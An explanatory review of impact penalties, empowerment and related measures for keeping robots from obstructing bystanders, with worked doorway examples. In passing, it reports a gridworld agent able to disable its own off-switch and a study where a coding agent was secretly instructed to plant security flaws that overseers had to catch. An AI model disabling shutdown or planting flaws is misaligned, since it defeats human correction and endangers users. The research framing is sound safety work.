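# Preserving other people's options as a safety criterion for robots and other embodied agents

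## What it means for a robot to reduce someone's options

Robot safety is mostly about keeping machines from hurting people, but a robot can also reduce people's options without touching anyone or damaging anything. For example, if a delivery robot stops in the only doorway of a room, nobody inside can leave. A safety criterion based on preserving other people's options counts that loss as a safety problem even if nobody is injured. The criterion would apply to any embodied agent, meaning any AI system that acts through a physical body, such as a delivery robot, a humanoid or a driverless car.

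The doorway case has real counterparts. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours in a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but one stopped right in front of a toilet door, in the way of everyone going in or out, and the people waiting could only stare at it. Brown and colleagues grant that the robots met the basic technical requirement of safety, since their sensors detected obstacles and their brakes worked, but argue that this requirement sets too low a bar.

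### Options, obstructions and bystanders

An *option* is something a person could do or reach from where they are, whether or not they want to. An *obstruction* is a loss of someone's options caused by an agent's position or actions, whether or not anyone is injured. A *bystander* is a person whom an agent affects but who neither uses nor operates it. Robotics researchers have long recognized the role of bystanders. Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, were developing a method for evaluating how robots and bystanders interact. The role matters here because bystanders did not ask for the robot, may know nothing about how it works and usually have no controls for it. The travelers outside the airport toilet were bystanders, but the cleaning staff were not, because they could take the robot over and drive it away.

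The words "whether or not they want to" mean that an option counts even if the person has no wish to use it. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) recounts an exchange between the seventeenth-century philosophers John Bramhall and Thomas Hobbes. Bramhall asked whether a man who is thinking about playing tennis is unfree if, unknown to him, somebody has closed the door of the court. Hobbes replied that the closed door is no impediment until the man wants to play. The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin disagreed with Hobbes, arguing that if only frustrated wishes counted, a person could become free just by giving up the wish.

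When a robot blocks a doorway, most people in the room are in the tennis player's position, because they were not about to leave. On Hobbes's view, the robot takes nothing from them until someone gets up to go, while on Berlin's view it has already taken away an option. There is also a practical reason to prefer Berlin's view for robots. A robot in a doorway has little way of knowing who is about to leave, and a fire alarm or a phone call can change what everyone in the room wants within a second.

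*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1959) describes an unfree person as one "prevented by others from doing what I could otherwise do", which excludes mere inability, such as being unable to jump ten feet into the air. Similarly, a robot parked on a staircase does not obstruct a person who could not have climbed the stairs anyway. Obstruction is broader in one respect than what Berlin calls "coercion", which must be deliberate, because a robot can obstruct someone without any intention to do so.

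### How obstruction differs from harm and from annoyance

Safety engineers already have a definition of harm, but it doesn't cover obstruction. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety clauses into standards, defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. IADC's *Harm*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, reproduces this definition. An older wording, which survives in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), specifies "physical injury" but is otherwise much the same. The people in the blocked room have suffered none of these things, so under either wording the robot in the doorway is at most a possible cause of harm, for instance if a fire starts.

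Recent writing about AI-driven robots tends to define safety as avoiding injury to people. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (Penn Engineering, 2026) presents Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being as the field's core principle. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sorts the physical risks of such systems into purposeful and accidental harm. One of its examples is a swarm of robots that gets caught in a logjam and runs people over while trying to free itself. The example doesn't mention people who are uninjured but stuck behind the logjam.

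Property damage is easier to distinguish from a loss of options. A robot can scratch a wall without restricting anyone's movement, or block a doorway without damaging the building.

Annoyance is harder to separate from obstruction because they often occur together. Annoyance is a feeling, while obstruction is a fact about what a person can do. A robot that beeps all afternoon annoys people without taking away any of their options, whereas one that blocks a back exit for an hour does take one away, though it may annoy nobody if nobody tries the door. Some cases are borderline. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), a report on a social robot in a church, describes tourists who were trying to photograph the building and had to work around the equipment, leaning against the plinth that held its microphone. They did lose something, perhaps a good place to stand, but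 it would be odd to call that a safety failure.

### What makes one obstruction worse than another

A definition that covers both the tourists and the people in the blocked room needs a way to grade how serious each case is. Severity depends mostly on how many people the obstruction affects, how long it lasts, what those people can no longer do, what other routes they have, and whether they can make the agent move.

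The number of people around a robot can change faster than its plan does. At the airport, one robot swept the floor around a closed gate without troubling anybody. Then a plane arrived while the robot was still doing the same job in the same place, and it got stuck behind a luggage trolley among disembarking passengers until the cleaning supervisor drove it away.

It is best to consider what people lose together with how long they lose it. In an airport, a robot halted in front of two groups of walkers, who stood for a few seconds and then went around it. A delay of a few seconds matters very little in a transit hall, but it could matter a good deal more if the robot were blocking an ambulance. Blocking a drinks machine for an hour would probably matter less than blocking the ambulance for a few seconds.

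How serious a case is often depends on what other routes the person has, and these differ from person to person. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with people who have mobility disabilities, cites an incident in which a delivery robot blocked a curb cut, the short ramp between street and sidewalk, so that a wheelchair user could not get out of the street. A pedestrian in the same spot would have stepped up onto the curb and perhaps not noticed the obstruction. The robot's position alone is therefore not enough to judge how serious an obstruction is. Even careful observers can find it hard to tell a narrowed route from a closed one. Passengers had to walk around the robot at the airport gate, and Brown and colleagues write in their text that it blocked the passengers' way but in a caption that it did not.

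A stranger blocking a doorway will nearly always step aside if someone says "excuse me", but a pedestrian who needs a robot to move often has no request that it can recognize. At the airport café, people in a queue moved apart to let a cleaning robot through, but it stayed where it was, wiggled slightly, and eventually went around them, so one of them had to move again. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found that pedestrians typically step aside while the robot keeps its course, and that the robots honk or play a recorded voice asking people to let them pass. The study calls this "robot privilege".

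Research on blocking has mostly taken the robot's point of view too. Mirsky and Shpiro, in *Recognition and Identification of Intentional Blocking in Social Navigation*, note that the overwhelming majority of studies of conflicts between moving people and robots concern collision avoidance. They offer a vocabulary for distinguishing deliberate from accidental blocking, but in their main example a hospital worker blocks a delivery robot by standing in front of it to type in a new request.

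It is not obvious how to weigh a thousand people delayed by a second each against one person stuck in the street for a quarter of an hour. Brown and colleagues describe an "accumulation of small frustrations" in the airport, which suggests that brief delays do add up. Whether they ever add up to a safety problem is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether we measure the average effect across people or the effect on whoever is worst off.

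### Why a body makes the problem special

Unlike a chatbot, a robot takes up physical space even when it is switched off. Every robot in a shared space therefore takes some options from other people, if only the option of standing where it stands. A rule that no robot may ever reduce anyone's options would keep robots out of buildings altogether, so a workable requirement must specify which losses are acceptable. Furniture takes up space too, but a robot's control system selects where the robot stands and can move it elsewhere, so it makes sense to set rules for that selection.

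Stopping a machine, a common safety measure in engineering, is also a less reliable way to make it safe when the machine has a body. Alexander Robey, whose research Penn Engineering describes, says that in the past it was often enough for robots to shut down at predefined limits. Mobile robots still rely on stopping. *But where are you going?*, a paper on robot motion in workplaces, points out that a triggered safety system typically causes an emergency stop, which overrides any considerate movement the designers planned.

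Stopping is a good way for a robot to avoid a collision, but it can also obstruct people. Brown and colleagues describe a "halting problem", in which people cannot tell whether a stopped robot is giving way or is stuck. In the transit hall, a mother and child chose a path around a halted robot just before it started moving into their path. The mother had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

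### A few terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the formal work on this subject uses the language of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, where the people are and whether the door is open. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as rolling one step forward. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step under a formula its designers chose, such as one point for every clean floor tile.

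The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts γ^*t* times its face value, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting also lets us measure delay as a partial loss of an option. Suppose that reaching the exit is worth 1 to a person and that γ is 0.9. An exit three steps away is then worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If a robot forces the person to take a twelve-step detour instead, the value falls to 0.9¹², or about 0.28. If the robot closes the only route, the value falls to zero. The loss from a detour depends heavily on γ. With γ at 0.99, the same detour lowers the value only from 0.97 to 0.89.

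The last term is the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing. Researchers often use it as a baseline, comparing what an agent's action causes with what would have happened had the agent stayed idle. Doing nothing causes little or no harm when a robot is parked in a corner, but it keeps everyone inside when the robot is already standing in the doorway.

### Where the question came from

A robot rewarded only for cleaning tiles gets no reward for keeping a doorway clear. Modern research on the problem starts from omissions like this. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how an agent can avoid harm that its designers forgot to forbid, and called this the problem of "negative side effects". In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over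 the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a room contains too many things that a robot could disrupt for anyone to list them all. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption elsewhere.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, also calls it laborious and brittle to spell out safety constraints one by one. It cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 work as an example of that approach. Amodei and colleagues had hoped for something more general, because they thought side effects were similar across very different tasks. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a place tends to reflect what people want. For example, people keep doorways clear so they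 can use them.

Amodei and colleagues first consider a general rule that penalizes an agent for any difference between the present state and the initial one. They reject it because the agent would resist every source of change, including other people's actions. A robot with that objective would have a reason to keep everyone in the room exactly where they were. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened under a passive policy, but they warn that suddenly stopping may not be passive, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Later researchers developed these suggestions into impact penalties, which lower an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world or what can still be achieved in it.

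Early work on side effects focused mainly on breakage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists a broken vase, scratched furniture and bumps into people, and it discusses discouraging actions that the agent cannot undo. A robot blocking a doorway passes that test because it can drive away at any time, however long people have been waiting. Amodei and colleagues came closer to the question of other people's options in a short passage on settings with several agents, where they call avoiding side effects a proxy for what designers really care about, which is not harming the interests of others. But when they discuss being shut in a small room, the agent is the one inside, and their point is how little influence it has from there.

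### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use formal theory to work out whose options a measure protects, and they sometimes find that a measure meant to protect people protects the robot's own abilities instead. Theory doesn't establish that a robot could calculate the measure in a crowded lobby. Simulations test whether agents trained on such a measure keep out of people's way, but the researchers decide how the simulated people behave. Building codes show how regulators keep exits usable without asking what each occupant wants, and laws and standards for robots show how much of that approach has carried over to them.

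Experiments with people can measure how long a robot delays someone at a door and how the person reacts. They provide less evidence about being trapped because, as *But where are you going?* points out, participants in a laboratory can leave at any time with little consequence. Field reports show that obstructions happen outside the laboratory and what they look like, but seldom how often they happen. Brown and colleagues, for example, picked their clips to illustrate particular problems, so nobody can estimate a rate from them. Safety tests for the AI models that control robots show which failures developers check for, but a failure that no test includes will not affect a score. Measurement cannot settle whether taking away an option wrongs a person who never meant to use it, so the evidence on that question consists of moral and legal argument.

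## Theory: side-effect penalties and the robot's own options

Designers use impact penalties to cover whatever they forgot to mention in the reward, such as keeping a doorway clear. Existing penalties mostly don't keep robots out of other people's way, because they measure what the robot can still do, and a robot parked in a doorway can still do almost everything it could do before.

### A baseline and a deviation measure

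Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two parts. The baseline is the situation with which the penalty compares the present one, and the deviation measure is a number for how far apart the two are. At every step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β (beta) is a weight that the designer chooses. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, while an agent that crosses a room doesn't have to break the vase in its path. A good value of β makes the penalty bigger than the moment saved by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

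The simplest baseline is the starting state, which Amodei and colleagues had already rejected because it gives the agent a reason to resist changes that other people make. In a test world that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to a goal square, and it can do so equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, and it is penalized for the loss. Agents with this baseline therefore learned to knock the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. It is a serious flaw in a robot that shares a room with people, because the robot takes away a person's option in order to keep its own penalty low.

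The *inaction baseline* is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for that. This baseline causes a different problem in a second test world, where the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Once the agent does so, the world differs from the baseline, in which the vase is broken, and the agent can be penalized for that difference at every step. To earn the reward with the smallest penalty, the agent lifts the vase off and then puts it back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

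The *stepwise inaction baseline* goes back only one step, to the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only when it rescues it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this baseline alone can miss delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just placed on a belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate the future from both the current state and the baseline state with the agent idle, and compare the two. With the stepwise baseline, their agents left the sushi alone and kept the vase off the belt.

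### Relative reachability

The deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed builds on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of a state x from a state s as

R(s; x) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy of the agent achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to x and γ is the discount factor. The present state has a reachability of 1, and a state that the agent can never bring about has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability is the average loss:

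d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, Σ sums over every state x, and the max makes only losses count. Averaging over states makes the penalty grow with the amount of damage. Earlier methods, which considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

A state can include the positions of people, but R measures how quickly the *agent* could bring that state about. The formula has no term for what anyone else can do.

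### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Their method, AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are side goals that serve only as yardsticks. For side goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

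penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the no-op, the vertical bars turn every difference into a positive number, and Σ adds up the differences over all the side goals. Because the units of the side goals are arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅), the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

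where r is the task reward and λ (lambda) is the weight, which has the same role as β above.

AUP is designed for the likely case that designers get the reward wrong and want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals has probably also kept its ability to pursue the goal the designers should have given it. The method therefore protects people who may want to give the robot a new task, a group that doesn't include bystanders.

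Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects to be switched off can improve its prospects on almost every side goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

### The five gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability and with altered versions of AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and each episode lasted at most 20 steps. It usually earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and a hidden score fell by 2 if it caused the side effect the world was built to test.

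In the Options world, taking the shortest path meant pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In Damage, a person paced across the agent's route, and the agent could bump into them. In Correction, the agent could disable its own off-switch. In Offset, the agent was rewarded for rescuing the vase from the belt. In Interference, a pallet was moving toward a person, and the agent could block it. The main AUP agent had a perfect model of each world, planned nine steps ahead and used 30 randomly generated side goals.

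| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a world model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
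| AUP counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability did worse largely because of its settings. It failed Offset because the tested version used the inaction baseline, and it failed Correction because it penalizes only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices.

Turner and colleagues were surprised by how little the side goals had to contain. The goals were random, so none of them described crates or people, and in Options about five were enough. The researchers concluded that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many.

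Two of the five worlds contain a person, but neither tests whether the agent obstructs someone who is trying to get past. In Damage, contact removes the person from the grid, so the penalty protects them in the same way it protects a vase, because their loss changes what the agent can do. Interference comes closer, because an agent in the wrong place keeps a pallet from reaching a person. But an agent with no penalty also passed that test, since blocking the pallet earned it nothing.

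### From future tasks to calibrated weights

The next paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), gave the idea a firmer foundation. They argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterward, so they rewarded the agent for staying able to complete a randomly chosen future task. On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere again, because a person who eats the sushi makes every later task involving that sushi impossible. To prevent this, they imagined a second agent that has followed the baseline policy so far, and gave the reward only when both agents have reached the goal of the future task. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). The real agent gets no extra reward for being faster than the imaginary one,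 so it has no reason to save the sushi. In worlds without randomness, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

In the sushi world, the version without a baseline interfered in every episode and the version with one never did. For larger worlds, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a neural network's estimate. With this estimate, side effects in their hardest box-pushing puzzle fell from 3 per episode to about 1.

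*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test suite by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced bigger worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its neighbors, so small disturbances can spread. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and its side-effect score depends on how much it disturbs green patterns unrelated to its task. The first agents trained on it earned high rewards but did a lot of damage.

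Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single side goal, generated by a neural network that had learned to compress images of the world into one number. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On one building task, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent. On another, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. The results were weaker on a removal task, where AUP caused about three quarters as many side effects, and on a more crowded building task, where it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. When the researchers set the penalty's weight too high, the agent stopped moving.

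They also warned that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its own side goals. Turner gave an example in the comments under *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a blog post by Victoria Krakovna under the username Vika (2020). If an agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, AUP won't count the damage, because it is too far away to take away any of the agent's options. AUP also gives no weight to the options lost by a person stuck half a meter behind a robot if none of the robot's side goals depends on whether that person gets out.

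Choosing the penalty's weight was also difficult. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the usual procedure, in which a designer starts with a high weight and lowers it until the agent does something useful. They point out that the range of useful weights can be narrow, so one reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

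A recent method adjusts the weight during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's formula but replace the side goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. After each action they update the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, though values in between are allowed. α (alpha) is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after harm and falls after safe actions. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is no higher than α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

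The experiment covered 300 software repairs. In about half of them, a coding agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Flawed patches got through in 5.0% of cases with a target of 5%, in 9.7% with a target of 10%, and in 55% without oversight. The agent solved 14.3% of the problems at the 5% target, compared with 29.0% without oversight. The method determines how cautious an agent should be, but whoever picks the overseers still chooses what to measure.

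Research on AUP has been fairly explicit that the options it protects are the agent's own. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes the research as a study of how pursuing one goal affects the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

### A robot in a doorway

In a small example, five cells lie in a row, with a person in cell 1 and the exit in cell 5. A robot rolls out of a recess beside cell 4 into cell 4 and stops. Before the move, the person could reach all five cells. Now they can reach only cells 1, 2 and 3, so they can't get to the exit.

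Suppose a state is just the robot's position, which can be the recess or any of cells 2 to 5. With γ = 0.99, the robot's move changes the reachability of those five positions as follows.

| Position | Reachability from the recess | Reachability from cell 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recess | 1 | 0.99 | −0.0100 |
| Cell 4 | 0.99 | 1 | +0.0100 |
| Cell 3 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | +0.0099 |
| Cell 5 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | +0.0099 |
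| Cell 2 | 0.9703 | 0.9801 | +0.0098 |

Only the recess has become harder for the robot to reach, by 0.01, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.01/5, or 0.002. The robot has moved to a more central position and gained options overall, but the person can no longer leave the building.

Under the stepwise baseline, moving back incurs a penalty of about 0.0079, roughly four times the penalty for blocking the way, because the four positions that had become easier to reach become harder to reach again. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, as AUP does, the penalty is about 0.0099 in either direction (before AUP's scaling).

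### Adding the person to the state

A penalty misses a person who isn't in the state, so each state now records where both the robot and the person are, which gives 21 possible combinations. In this example, the person moves first at each step, walks one cell toward the exit if the next cell is free, and never returns after leaving. The robot rolls into cell 4 as the person steps from cell 1 to cell 2.

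Inaction rollouts then compare two futures. If the robot stays idle in the recess, the person is outside three steps later. If it stays idle in cell 4, the person walks to cell 3 and waits there indefinitely. For each state x, the method of Krakovna and colleagues averages the reachability of x along each future, weighting the moment k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k.

In one state, the person is outside and the robot is in the recess. The unblocked future soon reaches this state, so the state's average reachability is 0.999. In the blocked future, the robot could back out at any moment, and the person would be outside three steps after it started to move, so the reachability is always 0.99³, or 0.970. The loss is 0.029, about the same as for a three-step delay. It stays at 0.029 even if the robot blocks the way for a thousand steps, because reachability assumes the best policy for getting to that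 state. That policy begins with the robot moving aside, and the score is the same whether or not the robot will ever do so.

AUP registers a larger effect. Suppose its side goals are to bring about each of the 21 states. In one of these states, the person is in cell 3 and the robot is in front of them in cell 4. In the blocked future this state lasts forever, and its average reachability is 0.9999. In the unblocked future the person soon leaves, and the average is 0.0099. The difference is 0.99, more than thirty times the loss above. Relative reachability ignores this difference because it is a gain for the robot, but AUP counts it in full.

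AUP penalizes this because the robot can now keep someone inside, so the penalty only looks like protection for the person. The same term works against the person when the robot considers moving away. The stepwise baseline compares moving away with staying in cell 4. If the robot backs out, the person leaves for good, and the state with the person stuck in cell 3 goes from fully reachable to unreachable. This time the change is a loss of 1, so relative reachability counts it too. Both penalties therefore treat letting the person out as a large, irreversible side effect. This result assumes that the person doesn't return, which is often true of people leaving a building.

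Relative reachability does assign a large loss when the person's chance to leave expires. Suppose the exit locks permanently ten steps after the robot has rolled in. The robot can free the person only if it starts moving while at least three steps remain. The loss for "person outside, robot in the recess" rises from 0.029 to about 0.92 (ignoring whether the door is locked in that state). If the exit locks after a hundred steps, the loss is about 0.39, because the rollout gives less weight to later moments. A fire or a departing train would create such a deadline, and a robot that could predict it would have a good reason to stay out of the way. An ordinary doorway has no deadline, so the loss stays small even if the person keeps waiting.

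### Doing nothing is free

These figures all apply to the moment when the robot moves. Under the stepwise baseline, a robot already in the doorway gets no penalty for staying there. When the action in AUP's formula is the no-op, each term becomes Q_i(s, ∅) − Q_i(s, ∅), which is zero whatever the side goals are. Even a side goal that perfectly described the person's wish to leave would therefore not penalize the robot for staying.

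Turner and colleagues intended this, and they list the absence of a penalty for not acting among the advantages of the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the same baseline for the same reason. The justification is that an agent isn't responsible for what happens when it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) accept that those outcomes can be bad, but don't count them as side effects because they hold that the agent doesn't cause them. In the comments under the blog post, Vika applies this reasoning to an agent that nobody ever deployed, saying that if someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

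The argument is convincing for an agent that is absent, but much less so for one whose body blocks the doorway. Lindner and colleagues note a similar exception, where an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. When a parked robot does nothing, the doorway stays blocked for the person in cell 3. Driverless cars that stop and block a road raise the same problem.

Going back to the older inaction baseline solves part of the problem. A robot that left the recess would be penalized 0.002 for every step it spent in cell 4 and nothing once it returned, so it would have a small but steady reason to go back. The 2020 paper recommends this baseline because of a similar case, where an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind then knocks over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.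 The older baseline gives it a reason to close the door, but also brings back offsetting. Neither baseline helps if someone switches the robot on while it is already in the doorway.

Calibrating the weight could make matters worse. Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. That assumption is false if the baseline action is "stay where you are" and the robot is blocking an exit. Each loss then raises λ, which makes the robot more likely to stay and cause another loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a suitable baseline action can be hard to specify. For a robot, it might have to be "go back to the recess".

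An agent can be penalized for doing nothing. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, built a small simulated world in which people ask for water and the agent has two steps to serve them. The agent is graded on what happens to the person who asked. If the water is poisoned, the agent needs the first step to replace it. Continuing with its own task harms nobody during that step, but it gets a low grade because it leaves too little time to help safely.

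For a robot in a doorway, the natural comparison is with a world in which the robot isn't there. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a similar baseline in 2017, in which the agent had never been deployed. Lindner and colleagues observe that this differs from doing nothing, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. But relative reachability cannot use such a baseline. An absent robot has no policies and can reach no states, so the robot loses nothing by being in the doorway, and the penalty is again zero. The comparison makes sense only if the measure counts what the person can reach.

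## Theory: measuring what other people are able to do

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate how much another person is able to do. Some count the places the person could end up in, while others count the goals the person could achieve. A robot could use any of these measures to estimate how much its position limits what someone else can do, which it can't do with the impact penalties.

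We can test all of them on the row of five cells. The person is again in cell 1, the exit is in cell 5 and the robot is stopped in cell 4. At each step the person can move one cell or stand still.

### Counting the places a person could reach

Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence its own future, measured in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to give artificial agents a motive that doesn't depend on any particular task. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, define it as

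E(r) = max I(S; A | r)

where r is the present state of the world, A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors register afterward. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions would tell an observer about the outcome. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do and not on what it is going to do. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity, because it is also the most information that a channel such as a telephone line can carry.

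If each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm (base 2) of the number of different outcomes. In four steps the person can be in any of the five cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. With the robot in cell 4, they can be in only three, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The robot therefore reduces the person's options by 0.74 bits.

A robot that maximized its own empowerment would be no more considerate than one with an impact penalty. Salge and Polani therefore suggest that robots also calculate the empowerment of the people around them. They propose three quantities to replace Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Human empowerment replaces the first law, *transfer empowerment* the second, and the robot's own empowerment the third. Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from the person's actions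 to the robot's sensors. It is high when the robot reacts reliably to what the person does, for example by moving aside whenever someone walks toward it. If the sensors register only the robot's own position, a robot that stays put whatever anyone does has zero transfer empowerment.

To calculate human empowerment, a robot has to recognize a person, model what that person can do and perceive, and predict the results of the person's actions. Mistakes about the person's body can greatly change the result. For example, a robot parked on a curb ramp would calculate almost no loss of empowerment, even for a wheelchair user, if it assumed that everyone can step up onto the curb.

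The formula also needs a time horizon, which Salge and Polani call the central free parameter. With a horizon of two steps, the person in cell 1 can reach three cells whether or not the robot is there, so the loss is zero. The formula can also miss the obstruction with a long horizon, because it considers only where the person could be at the end. If the robot leaves after 20 steps, the person could still be in any of the five cells after 100, so the loss is again zero. Salge and Polani think the method works best for preventing immediate obstruction. They point out that laws often limit people's freedom now to prevent damage later, and a robot with a short horizon would count only the lost freedom.

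Even with a suitable horizon, empowerment may fall only slightly when a person is trapped. Suppose a hall has 100 cells and one exit, and everything outside counts as a single place. Blocking the exit lowers a person's empowerment from 6.66 to 6.64 bits. Someone in a cupboard with two cells loses a full bit when a robot closes off one of them, about seventy times as much. The formula gives every outcome equal weight, so being able to leave the hall counts for no more than being able to reach any one cell inside it.

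*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), also notes that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. They argue that concern for others could develop without a separate measure of other people's options. A robot that can break down and has to keep itself running would have a reason to protect other agents whenever its own future options depended on them. This may be plausible for a robot that lives with the same people for years. But a pedestrian who passes a delivery robot once has almost no influence on its future, so the robot would have little reason of this kind to protect bystanders.

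### Estimating choice from behavior

Calculating someone else's empowerment requires a list of their possible actions and a simulator in which to try them. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They proposed three measures of the choice available to another agent, which they call the leader:

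- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps. This is the entropy of the leader's future state, and it is highest when many states are equally likely.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, which requires no look-ahead beyond one step.

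The helper doesn't need to know the leader's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that being able to reach many future states is useful for most goals, though they acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to help with a given goal.

They also had to prevent the helper from counting its own options. A state includes the helper's position, so a helper that maximized plain entropic choice could raise its score by wandering around at random. They therefore calculate the entropy of the future state given the helper's actions:

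H(S | the helper's actions, the leader's policy, the present state)

This removes the variety that the helper contributes itself.

All three measures depend on how the leader normally behaves, which is their main weakness as measures of obstruction. Suppose a fire alarm goes off and the person in cell 1 heads straight for the exit. After four steps they are certain to be in cell 5 without the robot, or in cell 3 with the robot in the way, so the entropy is zero in both cases. The robot would lower the entropy for someone strolling up and down the row, but not for the person who urgently needs to get out. Franzmeyer and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that the leader acts with some randomness, but the less random the behavior, the less the measures reflect the loss of the exit. The measures also give little weight to an exit that a person hardly ever uses, so they fit Hobbes's view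 of freedom better than Berlin's.

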